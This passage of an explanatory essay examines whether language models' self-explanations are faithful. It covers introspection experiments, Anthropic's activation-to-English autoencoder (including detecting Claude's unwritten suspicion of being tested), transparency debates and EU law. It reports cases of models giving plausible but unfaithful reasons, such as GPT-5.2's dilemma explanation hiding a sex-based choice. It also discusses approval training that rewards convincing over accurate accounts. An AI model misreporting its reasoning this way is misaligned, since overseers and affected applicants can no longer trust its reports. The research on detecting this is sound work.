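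Planted concepts meet the first condition because nothing in the input reveals them. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they planted no concept and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these trials as planted thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have been reporting that something was odd, without any information about what had been done to them.

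That doesn't show that they were unable to monitor themselves. Someone who feels faint may not know whether heat or hunger is to blame, and she has still noticed how she feels. Singh and colleagues accept this point, and they couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used. Judged by their two conditions, the studies come out like this:

| What the model reported | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
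|---|---|---|
| How it added 36 and 59 | No, since anyone could give the same account | No sign of it |
| Random weights | Unclear, since no observer saw the choices | Untested, and stored knowledge would be enough |
| Its own future answers | Yes, after training | Unproven, since it could work out the answer first |
| Grammar and temperature | No | No sign of it |
| Planted concepts | Yes, by design | Unproven, since it may only detect that something is odd |

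Two other studies have looked for the mechanism behind such reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies one component that influences whether a model reports an intervention, and another that influences where the model says it happened. The paper says these findings support a "functional metacognitive interpretation", but if the first component responds to any unusual activations, it could be a more elaborate form of Singh and colleagues' simple rule. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help to report a model's own signals, so they may do more than detect researchers' interventions.

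The firm doesn't need the second condition, that the model represents its own state as a state. If the applicant's address decided the verdict, and the model writes "his address" because the address decided it, the firm has the explanation it asked for. But the model's answer must be accurate and also depend on what decided the verdict. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions Morris and Plunkett's concern that a model can report an internal state accurately without the report depending on that state. Davidson likewise required that the manager's reasons cause the decision.

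### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can train models to give better explanations, but training also changes the models, so an explanation that was correct before training may be wrong afterward. Guo and colleagues examined this problem in the experiments where they trained models to predict what would happen if someone removed a hint.

The researchers worked out the correct predictions once, from the original model, and used them as labels throughout training. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the label is "my answer would change to B". By the end of training, the model might answer B in both cases. It will still predict a change if it has learned to copy its labels, but if its explanations have become tied to its own behaviour, it will predict no change, contradicting the label.

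They also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original ones, by minimising a total of this form:

total = error in the explanations + λ × change in the answers

λ sets how heavily changes in behaviour count. With λ at 1, the model's answers still drifted somewhat, and its explanations mostly changed with them. When the original and current models' behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for judging people's conduct in stories, and 63 per cent for refusing requests. With λ at 0, its answers drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. A likely reason is that the labels have to stay roughly true of the model while it learns from them, although Guo and colleagues also found some evidence against this.

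To test whether the model's answers and explanations had come to rely on the same activations, the researchers copied activations from one question to another and measured how far the answer and the explanation shifted. Across the places they tried, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected anyway because the request for an explanation contains the original question, and even the model trained with λ at 0 had a correlation of 0.527. The increase from 0.527 to 0.89 is the evidence that the explanations had become more closely tied to the answers.

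A model might still make these predictions by working out both answers and comparing them, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that their model has metacognitive awareness. The firm could get the same information by deleting the address and running the model again. Such explanations would be more useful when an application contains hundreds of details and nobody knows which to delete first.

### Whether choosing and reporting share machinery

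Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are accurate and grounded, meaning they arise from the process they describe. They repeated the random-weights experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model whose internals they could examine, and saved copies of it during training. They never trained the model to describe its choices, but it learned to do so, long after it had learned to choose well.

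| Training steps | Weights used and random weights | Weights reported and weights used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of what the model had learned and found that the later copy stored its preferences in earlier layers. Perhaps a preference has to be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. Results from a smaller, 40-layer model supported this idea. That model couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

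The researchers then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of scores were. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

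Those scores only estimate cause and effect, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching parts of the model on and off. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked, and tested the model on the *other* task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Davidson's "because" in a machine. In the models that reported accurately, some of what produced the choices also produced the account of them. The average similarity was still well below 1, and the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't show whether a particular model is reliable. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, like a manager who invents the point about budgets and happens to be right.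 The models' preferences were also simple weighted sums that the researchers had put there, and nobody knows whether the method would work for a decision about a real applicant.

### Turning activations into English

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and translate its activations. Anthropic's tool for detecting suspicions that Claude hadn't written down, a natural language autoencoder, does this with two altered copies of the model under study. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works:

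1. Record the model's activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns them into a short description in English.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

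FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Anthropic's tools reach an FVE between about 0.6 and 0.8 on three versions of Claude.

Šekrst and Geld object that this measures whether a description *identifies* a set of activations, which it can do without explaining their effects. Suppose the manager asks her colleague to fetch an application from a pile of forty and describes the applicant as "the man in the creased shirt". If the colleague was at the interviews, he will find the right application even if the shirt had nothing to do with the rejection. A false description can also work. If she says "the one who was sacked for theft", her colleague can still find the right application if he knows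 which two applicants she has confused.

The way Anthropic trains the verbaliser adds to this worry. Before the two copies start training together, the verbaliser learns from Claude's summaries of the text preceding each set of activations. So it starts by learning what a reader of the text would say, and a penalty keeps its style close to that starting point. Nothing in the training directly checks whether a description is true.

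Anthropic's researchers did check some descriptions in other ways. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the tool described a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to work out the corresponding change in activations, and applied that change to Claude. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

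Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests connect an activation to what a model does, but doubt that they justify everything in the tool's description. When the tool described a model as suspecting a test, the researchers varied how realistic the situations were, and the descriptions changed as expected. But an activation that responded only to artificial wording would have changed in the same way, even if the model had no belief that it was being tested.

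The firm can still use a description from this tool to decide what to test. If the description mentions the applicant's district, but changing the address doesn't change the verdict, the activations may have contained information about the district that didn't affect the decision.

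## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

If the manager explains her decision with a sentence about budgets, her colleague will usually accept it, but many people would expect the firm to show how its model works inside. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is unfair to machines.

### The case for one standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

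1. Opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from them.
3. It is therefore a mistake to ask for more.

For the first step, Zerilli and colleagues rely on evidence that people often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Even a judge who says how heavily she weighed each factor in sentencing can't say how her brain arrived at those weights. For the second step, they point out that ordinary reasons are enough for most purposes. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends have the explanation they wanted, and a record of her brain activity would only confuse them. A machine's explanation should be at the same level, that of Dennett's intentional stance. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have got the cheapest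 rate if she had done 10 per cent or less of her driving at night.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation. They think its strictness should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would probably accept a stricter rule for machines that had become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Three experiments in Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think we wrongly believe that we understand how other people decide. If that is the mistake, one way we could correct it is by demanding more transparency from human decision-makers, such as managers.

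Later writers have also argued that machines should only have to give reasons. *Deep opacity and AI*, a 2025 paper on data protection, holds that someone who asks "why?" about a decision wants reasons that justify it, and doesn't need full transparency. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) goes further and accepts what it calls "sound confabulation", a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification that may not reflect what caused the output. It claims that these justifications help people find faults in a system. That is hard to believe, because an engineer who wants to repair a biased program needs to know what biased it, and a good argument for its output could lead her to look in the wrong place.

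The first step of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because experiments showing that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons don't establish that machines are at least as transparent. The people who chose between homes, for instance, reported quite accurately what had mattered to them. When the philosopher Uwe Peters replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022, he knew of no experiment that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

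### Looking inside the machine

Two other philosophers, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argued in 2022 that machines should meet a stricter standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and acted on that belief. But to prevent another crash, investigators had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we can change a machine's design much more easily than a brain's, which makes us more responsible for what the machine does.

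Investigators wouldn't rely only on a pilot's stated reasons either. They would test her blood for alcohol or find out how long she had slept. They could therefore apply one standard to people and machines, examining each as deeply as the question requires and the evidence allows. Under this standard, machines would usually be examined more closely because more of their workings can be inspected. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, note that we know less about how brain activity develops, and which parts of it matter, than about artificial networks.

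Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that ordinary reasons are always available. A program that recognises dogs in photographs might depend on a combination of pixel values such as x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³, which corresponds to no belief that anyone could put into words. They conclude that people must then explain the program by its design. That would help an engineer, but a rejected applicant could not use such a formula. The firm would do better to use a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends, or to find out which changes to the application would have changed the decision. Finding those changes does not require attributing any beliefs to the model.

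Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but denies that a stricter rule for machines is a double standard. He argues that the standard should depend on what the opacity hides. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data, and may discover new ways of discriminating and of hiding it. Hill says we shouldn't trust a new kind of human with our decisions either, if their hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable.

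This is a good reason to test machines for influences that nobody would think of. The manager's colleague knows to watch for creased shirts and foreign accents, but few people would have guessed that a program was sorting messages about religion by the word "Posting". It is a weaker reason to worry less about people's decisions. If most managers share a prejudice against applicants over fifty, their decisions will be stable and uniform but will still keep a 55-year-old man from getting a job.

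### Reasons that people have to live up to

Peters thinks the argument for one standard overlooks the fact, also noted by McGeer, that other people expect us to live up to the reasons we give. Their expectation makes our later decisions easier to predict. A method such as LIME has no such effect on the program it explains. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program that attributes those predictions to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A person who had cited age might start to base her decisions on age, which would make her explanation true of her later decisions.

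He makes a similar point about hunches. A doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to say why, because she has forgotten the reasons she learned in training. Her hunch still developed from reasons that other doctors had examined. A program that found its own patterns in data has no such history, though a language model trained on medical textbooks is harder to classify.

Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines for these reasons, but his evidence even for that is thin. He cites the experiments with swapped faces and altered political answers, which didn't test whether anyone stuck to a *reason*. He also argues that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, which suggests they usually live up to what they say. But people may not notice when others are inconsistent. The manager's colleague could check her account only because he had ten old applications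 to look through, and most rejected applicants never see another decision by the same person.

The difference between people and machines also doesn't have to last. Peters was writing about explanations that come from a separate program, whereas a language model can take its own earlier words as input. If the firm screens a second applicant in the same conversation, the sentence "he has never managed a budget" is still part of the input and may affect the next verdict. If every application starts a new conversation, the sentence won't affect later ones, but the firm could copy the stated criterion into the model's instructions and check whether the model follows it. Peters objects that if explanations controlled an opaque program, it would lose some of the accuracy that made it worth using. A firm might accept that loss in return for predictable decisions.

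Until firms do something like this, Peters's practical warning is sound. People are used to treating a reason as a commitment, so they may assume that something holds a machine to its reasons and trust those reasons more than they should.

### Which differences matter

When the manager says that the man lacked budget experience, her colleague can use their shared background to fill in much that she leaves unsaid. He assumes that running a charity's accounts would have counted, and that a different typeface would not. A model may use the same words without applying them in the same way. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly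 there, GPT-4 answered no.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one may extend its reasons to new cases more as people do. This difference between people and machines is therefore not fixed, and researchers can measure it. Where it persists, it supports a stricter rule for machines, such as requiring the firm to give examples of what would have counted as budget experience. The same rule would make sense for a human specialist whose listener doesn't share her background.

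Unlike the model, the manager can lose her job or her reputation for a bad decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify demanding more transparency from the model, because people need such incentives to counter motives that can lead them astray, and a machine has no motives of that kind. Fear of blame also doesn't reliably make explanations more accurate, since a manager who rejected a man because of his age has a reason to cite the budget instead.

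Blaming a person means somebody has to answer for the decision, but the law can make a firm answer for its model. *Deep opacity and AI* similarly aims to enable people who use a system to explain the decisions they based on it. This difference between people and machines depends on who is liable. It supports placing a duty on the firm, but gives no reason to demand more accurate explanations from machines than from people.

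A model used by many firms can repeat the same error at all of them. Suppose ten firms are hiring, and each manager has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a particular man for some irrelevant reason. If the managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject him for such reasons is about six in a million. If all ten firms instead use the same model, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it has a flaw that makes it reject him, the chance that all ten reject him because of that flaw is also 30 per cent.

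Zerilli and colleagues rightly answer that some people's decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions, and that we should ask more of anyone whose decisions have such effects. Nor does every model affect many people, since a firm could use a model that nobody else uses. But when a model is used widely, it is easier to test than people are, because one set of tests can cover thousands of decisions, whereas a thousand managers would each need separate tests.

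Experimenters can rerun a model's decision but not a person's, and this is the most lasting difference between the two. To do so, they need access to the version of the model that made the decision, which someone must have kept. Testing can also be laborious. If an application contains 30 details, changing them one at a time takes 30 extra runs, and changing every pair takes another 435. If the model's answers vary by chance, each test needs several runs.

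The ability to rerun a model is a reason to require stronger evidence about how it reached a decision. A firm that could easily test whether an applicant's address decided the outcome has no excuse for offering only a plausible explanation. The same ability allows a looser standard for the model's own explanation, since the applicant no longer has to depend on it.

Developers often train models on people's ratings, which can reward an explanation for sounding right. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people considered an explanation and how well it predicted the model's answers to related questions. They warned that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more accurate.

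People also learn which reasons others find convincing, as Altay and Mercier emphasise, so the difference between people and models is one of degree. It could change, because developers choose what to reward. As long as they reward approval, we should give little weight to how convincing a model's explanation is. A regulator who demands reasons without checking them may encourage firms to build systems that are good at supplying reasons for anything.

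### One test for both

Whatever the rule, the same test can measure explanations by people and by machines. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the same decision-maker would do in other cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in two phases, which would work like this for the manager:

1. Show her colleague the man's application and the verdict, then ten new applications. He predicts her verdict on each.
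2. Give him her explanation of the first verdict and let him predict the ten again.
3. Compare both sets of predictions with her actual verdicts.

The colleague's improvement is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If he gets 6 of 10 right without the explanation and 8 of 10 with it, the gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Because he could have improved by at most 0.4, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

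normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

A score of 1 means that the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that it misleads. The first phase is essential because, if the manager rejects nine applicants in ten, her colleague can get 90 per cent right by always predicting a rejection, even if her explanation is useless. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion. If the explanation was useless and only two of his predictions changed, both changes would be improvements by chance about a quarter of the time.

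With people, the order also matters. If the manager explains the first verdict before she judges the ten new applicants, she may make her new decisions fit that explanation, as Peters expects. A good score would then show that her reason predicts her later decisions. Someone who wants to know whether it explains Monday's verdict should have her judge the new applicants first and ask for the explanation afterwards. The firm can avoid this problem with its model by running each application in a separate conversation.

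The test can detect some invented reasons. Chen and colleagues made a model justify answers it hadn't chosen, much as people given the swapped photographs defended faces they had rejected. The model's replies to related questions matched what people would infer from its explanations 83 per cent of the time when it explained its real answers, and 38 per cent of the time when it explained answers it hadn't chosen.

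### How models score

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients who might have heart disease and employees who might leave their jobs. In most of the tasks, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other models served as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions on average, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent. But between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

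A model that doesn't always give the same answer may be unable to get a perfect score. For one such model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78 per cent. The model's explanations reached 36 per cent, so inconsistency accounted for only part of the shortfall.

Much of the benefit didn't depend on inside knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, though the model's own explanation was consistently better. Similarly, the paid observers in the study of homes came close to the people who had chosen.

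Explanations written after an answer can help observers predict a model's behavior as well as reasoning written before it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and asked observers to predict a model's answers to altered versions. When the observer was a weaker model, post hoc explanations raised its accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points, and chains of thought raised it by 30. For a stronger model, the gains were 16 and 15 points. People also predicted better with explanations. The gains depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on who was predicting, so a fair comparison between the manager and the model would need the same observer and equally difficult cases.

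The results are worse for unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two models did not help observers in these cases. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the trained models made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Open-ended answers can also be hard to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that someone who knows a summary should include the key event still can't predict its exact wording.

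### A cause that never varies

An explanation can pass the test and still leave out a cause. Suppose the firm's model selects everyone who lives in the north of the city for an interview, but selects people from the south only if they have managed a budget. It rejects a man from the south, and its stated reason is that he has never managed a budget. That is true, but it omits the fact that he would also have got an interview if he had lived in the north.

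The firm first tests the explanation on ten applicants from the south. The observer predicts eight decisions correctly but gets two wrong, because those applicants had run small budgets for a sports club and he can't tell whether that counts as budget experience. The firm then tries ten applicants from the north, five of whom have no budget experience. The explanation leads the observer to expect five rejections, but the model selects all ten for interview.

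| Where the ten test applicants live | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, like the man | 6 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| North | 6 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

No one looking at the first row would suspect that addresses mattered. Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. If they had changed only other details of the story, its explanation might have seemed reliable.

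A tester therefore has to vary things that the explanation doesn't mention, including any that the law forbids a decision-maker to consider. Even then, an explanation can predict decisions well by citing something that accompanies the cause, as age might stand in for ethnicity in Peters's example. To tell the two apart, the tester needs cases in which only one of them changes, and these are much easier to make for a model than to find for a manager.

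### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check.

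The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A sound justification that has nothing to do with how the program worked would therefore not meet the requirement. The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

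An explanation of this kind would have told Ben, whom the bank refused a loan, that a steady income alone would make no difference.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with a system's help. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. So if the manager rejects a man on the basis of the model's ranking, he could ask about her part in the decision as well as the model's.

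Neither right would help him if she had rejected him without using a machine. To that extent, European law sets a stricter standard for machines, though discrimination law may still force her to defend her reasons in court.

Where firms can't feasibly explain each decision, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests substitutes, including published principles for the whole system and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The man wouldn't learn from the principles alone why the model rejected him, but a review could lead the firm to run his application again without the address.

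Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its starting date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and if the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, a rejected applicant may have difficulty relying on it before then.
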